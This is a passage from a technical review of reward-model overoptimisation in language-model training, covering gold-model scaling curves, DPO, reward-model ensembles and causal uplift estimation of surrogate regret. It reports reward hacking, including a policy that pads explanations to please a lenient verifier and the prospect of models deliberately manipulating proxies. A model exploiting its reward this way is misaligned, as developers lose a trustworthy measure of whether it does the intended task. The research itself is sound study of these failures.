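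For reinforcement learning, the gold score returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the *d* at which it peaks, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the figures are 2 and 4. The reinforcement-learning formula is wrong very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. Gao and colleagues kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

These formulas were chosen to fit data rather than derived from a theory, so the best evidence for them is that they predict new results. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples. They then ran the experiment with up to 60,000 samples, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well.

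### What moves the peak

The size of the proxy mattered a lot. With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly as the proxy grew, and *b* fell. For reinforcement learning, the same value of *a* worked for every proxy size, and only *b* had to vary. The trends were regular enough to predict the peak gold score from the proxy's size.

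More preference data also helped, though less regularly. Proxies of all sizes did little better than chance at predicting the gold model's preferences when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped, but training on the same comparisons four times did not. Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with equal error on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimisation, but found only weak evidence for this.

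The loss also depends on which answers the proxy gets wrong. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) calculates win rates for proxies that misjudge different answers. A proxy that misjudges the best answers can look acceptable at a small KL divergence, but its win rate falls sharply as the divergence grows. If a proxy ranks only the top 10% of answers correctly, its win rate soon approaches the best achievable.

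A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. But both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes and doubted that either model was capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy. They warned that the curves may not hold for models that are.

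In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the usual penalty for KL divergence raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably raise the gold score. Its effect on the gold score was the same as that of stopping training early. They acknowledge that this result may depend on the training settings.

Another option is to collect fresh labels and retrain the proxy as the policy changes. If the coefficients stay the same in every round and the distances *d* add up, dividing the training into *k* rounds adds b·d·log k to the final gold score. Four rounds would add about 1.4·b·d. This result is calculated rather than measured, and it can't hold for arbitrarily many rounds. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes later experiments by Wolf and colleagues, in which retraining slowed overoptimisation but brought smaller gains each time.

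### Training without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model and train directly on preference pairs. The best-known method of this kind, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the original model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven settings for how far a model could move from its original. GPT-4 then judged how often the model's summary beat the one in the dataset.

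Quality again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Models that were allowed to move far from their starting point often did best after only a quarter of a pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no deterioration.

This dependence on size need not contradict Gao's finding about policies, because in DPO the policy also serves as the reward model. A larger policy is therefore also a larger proxy, and Gao's larger proxies were harder to overoptimise too.

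Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. However, a quadratic in *d*, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as Gao's. The data therefore support a curve in which win rates rise and then fall, but do not determine its exact shape.

The downturn was hard to predict from training statistics. Among models of the same size, neither training loss nor a model's accuracy at telling preferred from rejected answers was clearly related to the quality of its summaries. A penalty on length did not remove the downturn.

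### A limit set by the preference data

Gao's curves show what happens as the KL divergence grows, but give no formula for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, treat the two as separate budgets. In their model, the gold rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If a policy may move by at most *K* nats and its developer has *M* comparisons, its gain in gold reward is at most

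σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where *p* is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The limit on data arises because *M* comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data carry no information about any other answer, so no method can do better than to pick the best of those 2pM. The largest of *N* normal draws averages at most σ·√(2·log N), which is why the limit contains a logarithm. The limit on divergence is σ·√(2K), or about 1.41·σ·d, which fits Gao's finding that gold scores at first rise roughly in proportion to *d*.

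The smaller budget sets the ceiling on the model's gain. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, letting the model move further cannot raise that ceiling, and ten times as much data raises the useful *K* by only about 2.3 nats. Developers cannot calculate a usable number from the formula because *p* is unknown.

It also doesn't explain the downturn. The proxy that Aouad and colleagues construct for their proof is the expected gold reward given the data. Optimising such a proxy harder can never lower the expected gold reward, so the gain levels off. The expected gold reward can fall only if the proxy uses its data badly, for instance by being too confident about answers unlike those in its training set.

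To test the theory, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached with up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Log M explained 99.0%, too close to distinguish from √(log M). With noise-free labels, √(log M) fit better than log M for the two larger proxies. The experiments only selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, and did not train a policy.

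### Newer models and a plateau

Wang, Du and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment with policies and proxies of 1 to 2 billion parameters from three recent model families (Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2). They divided the shortfall by the proxy's gain to get the share of that gain not matched by a gain in gold reward. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, this share was between 41% and 66%, depending on the pairing of policy and proxy.

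However, the gold score levelled off rather than collapsing, and ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty in their training, and they saw a somewhat larger fall with a looser penalty. This is compatible with Gao's result, since Gao's main runs had no explicit penalty. If a penalty works like early stopping, it will hold a model near the top of the curve when it happens to be set well.

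More preference data again made a large difference. In best-of-n sampling with 64 answers, the share of the proxy's gain that was not matched by a gain in gold reward fell from 42% with 5,000 training pairs to 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000. Whether the policy and proxy came from the same model family mattered much less. A proxy scored its own family's answers about 0.1 standard deviations too high, but this bias existed before optimisation and did not grow with it.

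The proxy's own score can also mislead a developer choosing between proxies. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compares three kinds of reward model in best-of-n sampling with up to 405 answers. The standard kind gave its chosen answers higher scores than the other two gave theirs, but the gold model scored the standard kind's choices lowest.

### Can a model stand in for the truth?

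In these experiments the "true" outcome is itself the output of a model, which can be wrong. For the riddle from Gao's paper, the answer with the highest proxy score out of 30,000 described a pothole as a "structural vulnerability". The gold model scored this answer 0.55 and the correct answer, "A sponge", 0.48. The gold curve for this riddle therefore shows the extra search as an improvement, even though it replaced the right answer with a wrong one.

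Averaging over many prompts mostly cancels random mistakes of this kind, but not mistakes that the gold model and the proxy share. Gao's proxies had the same architecture as the gold model and learned from its labels, so they may well have resembled it more closely than they resembled human judges. When the proxy and the gold model overrate the same answers, both curves rise and the experiment records no loss. Gao and colleagues also note that human labellers sometimes prefer an answer that only appears to be what they wanted, and that the experiment does not cover this gap between labels and intentions. For both reasons, the measured loss is more likely to be too small than too large.

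Using two gold models is only a partial remedy. Wang, Du and colleagues averaged the scores of two, which agreed with each other on 91.4% of test pairs. Both are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, so some of their agreement may come from their common origin. Judges from an unrelated family agreed with the gold score only 85% to 86% of the time. An average score can also miss a change in one kind of behaviour. Policies trained against the Llama proxy stopped answering most simple factual questions while the gold score levelled off.

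A stricter test replaces the gold model with an exact calculation. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why a set of access rules had allowed or blocked an action. The rules depend on ten features, such as the user's role, and there are only 124,416 possible cases, so a program can work out exactly which features decided each one. The true reward was high when an explanation cited those features and no others. One proxy checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so it did not penalise citing extra ones.

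Over 150 training steps against this proxy, the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667, while the proxy reward ended at 0.940. One typical explanation late in training cited eight features when only three had decided the case. The same training on the exact reward raised the true reward to 0.871 on average. The loss from using the proxy is 0.064 relative to the starting model and 0.204 relative to training on the exact reward.

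Arunkumar and colleagues also found flawed proxies that did no harm, including one that did not distinguish between closely related features. In replications with other models and settings, training against the harmful proxy always ended with worse performance than training on the exact reward. The gap was clear in seven of ten runs, but its size varied and they could not explain why. The task is narrow, but the result shows that overoptimisation does not depend on using one model to judge another. It also gives little reason to expect coefficients from one laboratory to hold in another.

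Neth's policy of stopping once things get worse requires knowing the true score, and researchers could plot the curves here only because they could check the "true" outcome at any time. Sometimes it is enough to have correct answers for a small share of the prompts. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), accuracy dropped sharply late in training while the reward kept rising, but including correct answers for just 1% of the prompts prevented the drop.

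### Disagreement between reward models as a warning

Developers who have no true score can train several reward models and check whether they begin to disagree. Reward models trained on the same preferences should agree on answers like those in the data and disagree more on unfamiliar ones. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that identically trained reward models gave different scores to the same answers, because of limited data and randomness in training. There is some evidence that disagreement grows as a policy changes. Wang, Du and colleagues flagged answers that one proxy scored much higher than another, using a threshold that flagged 5% of answers before reinforcement learning. The flagged share rose to 8.2% during training.

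Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what such a signal can detect. Suppose each of *J* reward models makes an error with two independent parts, one that all the models share, with variance *C*, and one of its own, with variance *U*. Then

- the error of their average score has variance C + U/J, and
- their expected disagreement is U·(J − 1)/J.

The second formula does not include the shared error, so reward models that disagree less can still have a less accurate average. Four reward models with C = 1 and U = 1 have a disagreement of 0.75, and their average has an error variance of 1.25. Four others with C = 0 and U = 4 have a disagreement of 3, but the error variance of their average is 1. Adding more reward models shrinks only U/J, so a search for high scores can still exploit the shared error.

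Better statistics cannot recover the shared error from the scores either. If every reward model overrates long answers by the same amount, the scores are the same as if long answers really were that much better. Afrin and Shihab prove that telling the two cases apart requires an outside measure of quality or an added assumption. Rising disagreement among the reward models is therefore a reason to check the language model's answers, but steady agreement is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

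Afrin and Shihab cite earlier experiments which found that ensembles can still reduce the loss, particularly when the reward models already differ before preference training. But combining their scores cautiously does not always help. Wang, Du and colleagues trained one policy on the lower of two proxies' scores and another on a single proxy. The first policy's answers beat the starting model's 61% of the time, and the second's did so 67% of the time.

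Afrin and Shihab show that when an ensemble is checked against one gold model, noise in the gold score looks exactly like an error that all the reward models share, so the ensemble seems worse than it is. Their correction compares the ensemble with two outside measures and counts only the errors that appear against both. This works if the two measures err independently of each other and of the reward models, which is more plausible for an exact checker and a separate judge than for two closely related language models.

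## How can an experiment show who is helped and who is harmed?

The gold-model curves are averages over many prompts, so a curve can rise even when answers to some prompts get worse. Marketers had the same problem with promotions. A campaign can raise total sales while wasting most of its budget, and it can drive away some customers who would otherwise have bought. Marketers developed uplift modelling to work out whom to contact.

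The method starts from what each customer would do with and without the promotion.

| Customer | Buys if not contacted | Buys if contacted | Effect of contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuaded | No | Yes | +1 |
| Would buy anyway | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Will not buy | No | No | 0 |
| Put off by contact | Yes | No | −1 |

An ordinary model trained on past purchases gives its highest scores to people who are likely to buy, and many of them would buy anyway. *Causal Post-Processing of Predictive Models* (Fernández-Loría, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem with churn scores, which estimate how likely a customer is to cancel a subscription. A company uses these scores to decide who gets a discount, but some of the customers most likely to leave will leave whatever they are offered.

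Suppose contact raises the chance of a purchase from 80% to 81% in one group and from 10% to 18% in another. A model that predicts purchases ranks the first group higher, even though 100 messages bring in one extra sale there and eight in the second group. An uplift model predicts the increase due to contact. It has to learn this from groups, because a customer who bought after being contacted might have bought anyway.

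### The treatment and the assumptions

For an AI system, the treatment is a change that developers can make for some cases and not for others, such as a new ranking rule, a new chatbot version or a different weight on one term of the reward. Changing a reward weight usually means retraining, so users receive a new model that may also differ in other ways. Comparing it with the old model measures the effect of that particular retrained model, and another training run with the same weight might have a somewhat different effect.

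Developers can observe some chatbot outcomes under both treatments, which isn't possible with Holland's fourth grader. They can give both versions of a chatbot the same prompt and check, for example, whether the code each one writes runs. They still can't observe what the same user would have done after reading the other answer.

Uplift is a difference between two averages that anyone can compute from the records:

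E[Y | T = 1, X = x] − E[Y | T = 0, X = x]

where T is 1 for treated cases and 0 for untreated ones. Zhang and colleagues prove that this equals the CATE under three assumptions. The first is that there is no unmeasured confounding, which means that among cases with the same recorded characteristics, who gets the treatment has nothing to do with their potential outcomes. Random assignment guarantees this. Without it, the data cannot confirm the assumption. If a company gives a new model to users who ask for it, for instance, those users may be more skilled or more enthusiastic than others with the same records.

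*Quasi-Oracle Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Nie and Wager, 2017) gives an example of how much confounding can matter. In a study of phone calls urging people to vote, some people were more likely to be called than others. A simple comparison suggested that a call raised turnout by 4 percentage points. An analysis that adjusted for the different chances of being called found with high confidence that any effect was smaller than 1 point.

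The second assumption is overlap, which means every kind of case must have some chance of being treated and of not being treated. If paying customers always get the new model, no comparison can show how it affects them.

The third assumption is no interference between users, which can be violated by a forwarded promotional email or by competition for the same things. Suppose a new ranking rule on a housing site helps treated users find ten more flats, all of which untreated users would otherwise have rented. If the groups are the same size, the treated group ends up 20 flats ahead, even though giving everyone the new rule would not house any more people. The assumption can also fail when a system keeps learning during a test, because one group's behaviour then changes what the other group sees. Platforms can reduce the problem by randomising whole cities or communities, but this leaves them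 with far fewer units to compare.

### Estimating effects for different users

The simplest approach is to train one model to predict satisfaction from a user's characteristics and the feed they got. An analyst then uses the model to predict each user's satisfaction under each feed, and the difference is the estimated effect on that user. Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning*, call this the S-learner, for "single". The feed is one input among many, so a model that discards weak inputs may discard the feed and predict no effect for anybody.

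The T-learner fits one model to treated users and another to untreated users, then subtracts the second model's prediction from the first's to estimate the effect. The treatment can no longer be ignored, but the two models make separate errors. In an example from Künzel and colleagues, the true effect is 1 for everyone, with ten treated cases and many untreated ones. Ten cases are too few to reliably fit much more than a straight line, while the larger group is enough to fit a complicated curve with jumps. The difference between the line and the curve also has jumps, so the estimated effect varies even though the true effect is constant.

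Kennedy (2020), in *Optimal Doubly Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, simulates a treatment that has no effect. Treated and untreated outcomes follow the same jagged curve, but 90% of cases on one side of the range are treated, compared with 10% on the other. Separate models fitted to the treated and untreated cases smooth the curve in different places, so subtracting one from the other gives an estimated effect that isn't zero. A developer who relied on this estimate might conclude that a system harms people it does not affect.

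The X-learner, which Künzel and colleagues introduced, adds a second stage. For each treated user, the analyst subtracts the untreated model's prediction from the observed outcome. For each untreated user, the analyst subtracts the observed outcome from the treated model's prediction. This gives a rough effect for every user. The analyst then fits one model to the rough effects of treated users, τ̂₁, and another to those of untreated users, τ̂₀, and combines them:

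τ̂(x) = g(x)·τ̂₀(x) + (1 − g(x))·τ̂₁(x)

The weight g(x) is usually the probability of treatment. When only ten of many cases are treated, that probability is small, so nearly all the weight goes to τ̂₁, which compares ten real outcomes with a well-estimated curve. A straight line fitted to those ten differences will be roughly flat, as it should be.

Nie and Wager's R-learner works with residuals. The analyst first predicts each user's outcome from their characteristics alone, m̂(x), and their probability of treatment, ê(x). The estimated effect is then the function τ that minimises the average of

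[(Yᵢ − m̂(Xᵢ)) − (Tᵢ − ê(Xᵢ))·τ(Xᵢ)]²

usually with a penalty for complexity. Take the regulars in the invented feed example, whose satisfaction averaged 36 with the click-ranked feed and 50 with date order. If a coin toss decides the feed, their overall average is 43 and T − ê is either ½ or −½. Regulars with the click-ranked feed average 7 below 43 and the others 7 above, and τ = −14 accounts for both. Anything that affects satisfaction equally under both feeds is already in m̂, so τ can be simple even when m̂ is complicated.

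*Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* (Wager and Athey, 2015) describes the causal forest, a method that estimates treatment effects for users with different characteristics. Each tree in the forest repeatedly splits users into groups by their characteristics. In each final group, or leaf, the estimated effect is the average outcome for treated users minus the average for untreated users. The forest averages the estimates of many trees, each grown on a random part of the data.

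*Honesty in Causal Forests* (Hou and Fernández-Loría, 2025) analyses a rule for choosing how to split users into two groups. The rule scores a split by squaring the difference between the two groups' effects and multiplying the result by each group's share of the users. If newcomers (+10) and regulars (−14) each make up half of the users, separating them scores ½ × ½ × 24² = 144, while a split by month of birth would score close to zero.

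In simulations by Künzel and colleagues, none of the S-, T- and X-learners was best in every case. The S-learner can do well when the treatment has no effect, because it pools all the data. The T-learner can do well when treated and untreated outcomes follow quite different patterns.

### The doubly robust score

The doubly robust learner, or DR-learner, gives each user a score whose average is the treatment effect, then fits a model that predicts the score from the user's characteristics. The score is

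φ = μ̂₁(x) − μ̂₀(x) + T·(Y − μ̂₁(x))/ê(x) − (1 − T)·(Y − μ̂₀(x))/(1 − ê(x))

where μ̂₁ and μ̂₀ are the predicted outcomes with and without treatment. The first two terms are the T-learner's estimate, and the rest corrects it by the amount the prediction missed. If one user in four is treated, dividing by ê makes each treated user's error stand for four.

Suppose the models predict that a regular's satisfaction will be 40 with the click-ranked feed and 50 with date order. A coin toss gives her the click-ranked feed, and she reports 30. Her score is 40 − 50 + (30 − 40)/0.5 = −30. Her score alone is a poor estimate of the effect on her, but the average score over many regulars can accurately estimate the average effect on them.

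To see why the score tolerates an error in one of its parts, take the terms for the treated outcome. If the true average outcome is μ₁ and the true probability is e, they average μ̂₁ + (e/ê)(μ₁ − μ̂₁), which differs from μ₁ by

(μ̂₁ − μ₁)(ê − e)/ê

This is a product of two errors, so it is zero if either the outcome model or the probability is correct. The terms for the untreated outcome work the same way. Suppose the true average for regulars with the click-ranked feed is 36 but the model predicts 46. The correction removes the whole 10-point error if it uses the correct probability of 0.5, but leaves an error of −2.5 points if it uses an estimate of 0.4. *CATE meets ML* (2021) states that, with enough data, the estimate approaches the true effect if either part is correctly specified.

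In a randomised experiment, the developer sets each user's probability of treatment and so knows it. A bad outcome model therefore makes the estimates noisier but does not bias them. Kennedy shows that much the same protection applies to effects that vary between users. The DR-learner's extra squared error, compared with an ideal analyst who could see both potential outcomes, is at most a constant times the product of the squared errors of its probability model and its outcome model. In his simulation of a treatment with no effect, a method using only the probabilities had nearly 20 times the variance of the doubly robust estimates.

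The score's weakness is that it divides a treated person's error by the probability of treatment. In the voting data, about 3% of people were treated, so the division multiplies that error by about 32. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) therefore recommends working with residuals, as the R-learner does, when there is good reason to think the effect is constant.

### Why analysts split the sample

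Flexible models partly memorise their training data. If an outcome model was trained on a user's outcome, its prediction for her will be too close to that outcome, and the correction in the doubly robust score will be too small. Kennedy therefore divides the data into three parts: one for estimating the probabilities, one for fitting the outcome models, and one for computing the scores and fitting the final model. The analyst can then rotate the parts and average the three results, so that each part is used for every step. Nie and Wager likewise predict each user's outcome with models fitted without that user's data.

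Causal forests have a related problem. They try many splits and favour those that look good partly by luck. If they then use the same data to estimate the effects in the leaves, they exaggerate them, and a group that seems to be harmed will seem more harmed than it is. The usual remedy, called honesty, is to choose each tree's splits with one part of its data and estimate the effects with another. Wager and Athey's proof that a forest can give valid confidence intervals in large samples relies on honesty.

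Honesty leaves less data for finding the right groups. Hou and Fernández-Loría illustrate this with a treatment that helps half the population and harms the other half by the same amount, depending on one characteristic among many. A tree with a single split reveals this difference only if it splits on that characteristic. If an honest tree does so 60% of the time, its estimates average only 60% of the true benefit or harm. Across 7,500 benchmark datasets, honest forests needed up to 27% more data to match the accuracy of forests that used all their data for both steps. Honesty worked reasonably well where effects varied little or the variation was hard to detect. These results concern accuracy, so they don't count against honesty when the aim is a valid confidence interval.

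### Checking a model when no individual effect is visible

Analysts normally test a predictive model by comparing its predictions with outcomes it has not seen. Wager and Athey point out that this is generally impossible for treatment effects, because the effect on an individual test case cannot be observed. Nie and Wager avoided this problem by adding an artificial effect to the voting data, where the calls themselves had almost no effect, so they knew the right answer. This tests a method well, but a developer also needs to check a particular model on a real system.

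The usual check compares groups. For example, a developer might give a random half of test users a new version of a chatbot and record whether each user solves the problem they came with. An uplift model, trained on other data, ranks the users by their predicted benefit from the new version.

| Users by predicted benefit | Solved, new version | Solved, old version | Difference (points) | Extra problems solved per 100 users if the new version goes to this quarter and those above |
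|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | 90% | 60% | +30 | 7.5 |
| Second quarter | 75% | 60% | +15 | 11.25 |
| Third quarter | 55% | 50% | +5 | 12.5 |
| Bottom quarter | 20% | 30% | −10 | 10 |

Plotting the last column against the share of users treated gives an uplift curve, which is closely related to the Qini curve that Radcliffe proposed in 2007. Choosing users at random would give a straight line from 0 to 10, so the gap above that line shows how much better the ranking is than random choice. The curve peaks at 75% and then falls because the new version harms the bottom quarter of users on average. Giving it to everyone would result in 2.5 fewer solved problems per 100 users than leaving that quarter with the old version.

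Curves like this are noisy. With 100 users per version in each quarter, the −10 would have a standard error of about 6 points. Finding harm in small groups takes large samples. Bokelmann and Lessmann (2022), in *Improving Uplift Model Evaluation on RCT Data*, reduce the noise by adjusting each outcome for a separate model's prediction. In their tests, this cut the test data needed by about 10%.

The curve measures only how well the model ranks users. If the true effects were +30, +15, +5 and −10, a model that predicted +60, +30, +10 and −20 would produce the same curve as a model that predicted them correctly, even though its predictions were twice as large as they should be. Analysts can catch this error by checking calibration, comparing the average predicted effect in each group with the observed difference. Calibration matters whenever the treatment has a drawback, because the developer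 has to know whether the benefit is large enough to justify it.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Causal Ranking*, argue that uplift and Qini curves misrank people with negative outcomes and can therefore favour a biased model over an unbiased one. A simple count-based version of the curve suggests how this might happen. It adds 1 for each treated success, subtracts 1 for each untreated success, and adds 0 for each failure, wherever the model ranks it. But failures are informative, because a user who failed with the new version was not helped by it, and a user who failed with the old version could not be harmed by the new one.

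Zhu and colleagues propose a "principled uplift curve" that gives equal value to positive and negative outcomes, and a way to train models on it. They report less biased evaluations on simulated and real data. One way to give failures equal value is to subtract 1 for each treated failure and add 1 for each untreated failure. This is the same, apart from a factor of two, as subtracting ½ from every outcome before using the simple count, so it resembles Bokelmann and Lessmann's adjustment. Bokelmann and Lessmann consider the ordinary curves unbiased, though noisy, when assignment is random. If they are right, the new curve should help most in small tests, and a large randomised test should rank the models correctly with either curve.

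### Harm hidden inside a group

The difference in each quarter is itself an average, so even the top quarter may include people whom the new version harms. Over all four quarters, 60% of users solved their problem with the new version and 50% with the old one. Let *h* be the share helped by the new version, *d* the share harmed by it, and *a* the share who would succeed with either. Then

a + h = 0.60 and a + d = 0.50

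so h − d = 0.10. The experiment fixes this difference but neither share. Everyone harmed would have succeeded with the old version, so *d* is at most 50%. Everyone harmed also fails with the new version, and only 40% of users do, so *d* is at most 40%. Both ends of the range from 0 to 40% fit the results.

| | Helped | Harmed | Succeed with either | Succeed with neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least possible harm | 10% | 0% | 50% | 40% |
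| Most possible harm | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0% |

A larger experiment would measure the 60% and the 50% more precisely, but it could not tell these two populations apart. Information about the users can narrow the range. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that the share harmed lies between

E[max(μ₀(X) − μ₁(X), 0)] and E[min(μ₀(X), 1 − μ₁(X))]

where μ₀ and μ₁ are the success rates without and with treatment among users with the same characteristics. These bounds are sharp, which means that every value between them is consistent with the data. If the analyst knows only which quarter each user is in, the lower bound is a quarter of 10%, or 2.5%. The upper bound is the average of 10%, 25%, 45% and 30%, or 27.5%. The developer now knows that the new version harms somebody, and that it harms at most 27.5% of users instead of 40%.

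Better information can narrow the range further, but Kallus shows that the range shrinks to a single number only in extreme cases, where one of the versions always produces the same outcome for nearly every kind of user whose treatment changes. Even the best policy may leave some people worse off than they could be. In the example, that policy gives the new version to the top three quarters of users and the old one to the bottom quarter. Kallus's formula for the best policy implies that up to 25% of users might have succeeded only with the version they did not get.

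A high upper bound is not evidence of harm. If a developer compared a chatbot with an identical copy and each solved half of users' problems, the bounds on the share of users harmed would be 0 and 50%. Some users might succeed with the original and fail with the copy because a chatbot's answers vary between attempts. If each attempt independently had a 50% chance of success, a quarter of users would count as harmed by the switch.

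### When a non-causal score ranks people better

Estimating how effects vary takes a lot of experimental data, and many organisations choose whom to treat by predicted risk instead. Sharma and Wilder (2025) compared the two approaches in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, using five randomised trials, including some of grants to poor families, job training and smaller school classes. To simulate accurate effect estimates, they gave the model part of the outcome data in advance. Targeting by effect then did substantially better than targeting by risk, even when they added confounding. But in most of the trials, the data actually available were too limited to estimate accurately how effects varied.

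In that situation, a score that doesn't measure an effect may be the better guide. Fernández-Loría and Loría (2022), in *Causal Scoring*, distinguish between estimating the size of the effect on each person, ranking people by effect, and identifying those for whom the effect exceeds a threshold. A score can be useless for the first task and still work well for the other two. In their advertising example, targeting people by such scores worked about as well as, or better than, targeting them by estimated effects.

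If an advert multiplies everyone's odds of buying by 1.65, someone with a 2% chance of buying gains about 1.3 percentage points, someone with a 10% chance gains about 5.5, and someone with a 50% chance gains about 12. Ranking people by their chance of buying therefore also ranks them by effect, as long as nobody starts much above 50%. The ranking fails among people who were very likely to buy anyway, since someone with a 90% chance gains only about 3.7 points. A company can estimate the chance of buying from years of ordinary sales records, but it has to estimate effects from a much smaller experiment. Random error may then make a ranking by estimated effect less accurate than a ranking by chance of buying.

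Such a score cannot show harm on its own, because it would be the same if the advert put everybody off. Fernández-Loría and colleagues use a small experiment to adjust it. With little data, they assume that the effect rises with the score and estimate only how large it is at each level. This can show whether people with low scores are harmed on average, but it will miss a harmed minority among the high scorers. With more data, they can use the score as one input to a fuller model of the effect, which could find that minority if the recorded characteristics distinguish its members from other high scorers.

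Fernández-Loría and Loría also consider using the estimated effect on a proxy as the score. A platform could give the click-ranked feed to the users whose clicks it raises most, and this would lose no satisfaction if the feed also raised those users' satisfaction most. But if the feed raised clicks among regulars while lowering their satisfaction by 14 points, the platform would give it to the people it harms, and the resulting loss would be surrogate regret.

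## How is the loss from following a proxy calculated?

A platform that knows how a new feed affects both clicks and satisfaction can calculate how much satisfaction it loses by using clicks alone to decide who gets the feed. The two effects can be measured in separate experiments on different people, as long as both experiments sample the same population and record the same characteristics. *Evaluating Surrogates in Individual Treatment Regimes* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) defines this loss, shows how to estimate it and tries the method on advertising data.

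### Where the two policies disagree

Let τ_S(x) and τ_Y(x) be the feed's conditional average treatment effects (CATEs) on clicks and on satisfaction. If the feed can go to everyone, the best policy for clicks, π_S, gives it to every kind of user whose clicks it raises. So π_S(x) is 1 when τ_S(x) is positive and 0 otherwise. The best policy for satisfaction, π_Y, follows the same rule with τ_Y. In this notation, surrogate regret is

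R = E[Y(π_Y)] − E[Y(π_S)]

Users who get the same feed under both policies are equally satisfied under both, so only disagreements count. The clicks policy can withhold the feed from users it would have helped, or give it to users it harms. Either way, the average loss among those users is the size of the effect on their satisfaction, which gives

R = E[ |τ_Y(X)| × 1{π_Y(X) ≠ π_S(X)} ]

where the last factor is 1 for users on whom the policies disagree and 0 for everyone else. The effect on clicks enters only through its sign. A proxy that gets the sign wrong for many users costs little if the feed hardly affects their satisfaction.

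Take an invented platform with three groups of users.

| Group | Share of users | Effect on clicks | Effect on satisfaction | Clicks policy | Best policy | Contribution to regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | +4 | +2 | Feed | Feed | 0 |
| 2 | 30% | +3 | −1 | Feed | No feed | 0.3 |
| 3 | 20% | −1 | +1 | No feed | Feed | 0.2 |

The clicks policy raises average satisfaction by 0.5 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.7 points compared with giving nobody the feed. The best policy raises it by 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.2 points. Regret is the difference, 0.5 points, or about 42% of the attainable gain.

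An ordinary A/B test of the feed would not reveal this. Averaged over all users, the feed raises clicks by 2.7 points and satisfaction by 0.9. If the platform used those averages to predict satisfaction from clicks, it would expect each extra point of clicks to bring a third of a point of satisfaction. The clicks policy raises clicks by 2.9 points, so the platform would expect satisfaction to rise by 0.97 points, but it rises by only 0.7, a shortfall of 0.27. If everyone had the feed before, switching to the clicks policy would lower satisfaction by 0.2 points.

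Regret also depends on which user characteristics the platform recorded. Suppose the platform cannot tell groups 2 and 3 apart. Across these two groups, which together make up half of users, the feed raises clicks by 1.4 on average and lowers satisfaction by 0.2. The clicks policy now gives everyone the feed, which raises average satisfaction by 0.9. The best policy possible with these records gives the feed only to group 1 and raises it by 1.0. Regret therefore shrinks to 0.1, even though the clicks policy is still 0.3 short of what a platform with full records could achieve.

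The finer records therefore made users worse off. The clicks policy gained 0.9 without them and 0.7 with them, because it used them to take the feed away from group 3, whom the feed helps. Better information about people therefore doesn't guarantee a better result when the rule is optimised for a proxy. Opocher (2026), in *Better Measurement or Larger Samples?*, studies the more familiar case in which the rule is optimised for the true outcome. He compares every rule with an ideal one based on traits that the policymaker can only estimate. In data from a cash-transfer experiment in India, adding entrepreneurs' ratings of one another's business skill to the targeting rule raised average welfare by a few per cent.

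### Gain and efficiency under a budget

A small regret can mean that the proxy is good at identifying whom to treat, or that the treatment has very little effect on anyone. Xu and colleagues therefore add two measures that compare the same policy with other baselines. Both allow for a budget λ, the largest share of users who can receive the treatment. The clicks policy π_{S,λ} treats users in order of how much the treatment raises their clicks, from most to least, until the budget runs out, but never treats anyone whose clicks would fall. If the budget can't cover all the users tied at the cutoff, the policy picks among them at random.

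*Surrogate gain* compares this policy with treating nobody:

G(λ) = E[τ_Y(X) × π_{S,λ}(X)]

*Surrogate efficiency* compares it with treating a random share λ of users:

V(λ) = E[τ_Y(X) × (π_{S,λ}(X) − λ)]

Regret under a budget compares the policy that follows the proxy with the policy that achieves the highest satisfaction within the same budget. The measures for the invented platform are as follows.

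| Budget | Gain of clicks policy | Gain of best policy | Regret | Gain of random treatment | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
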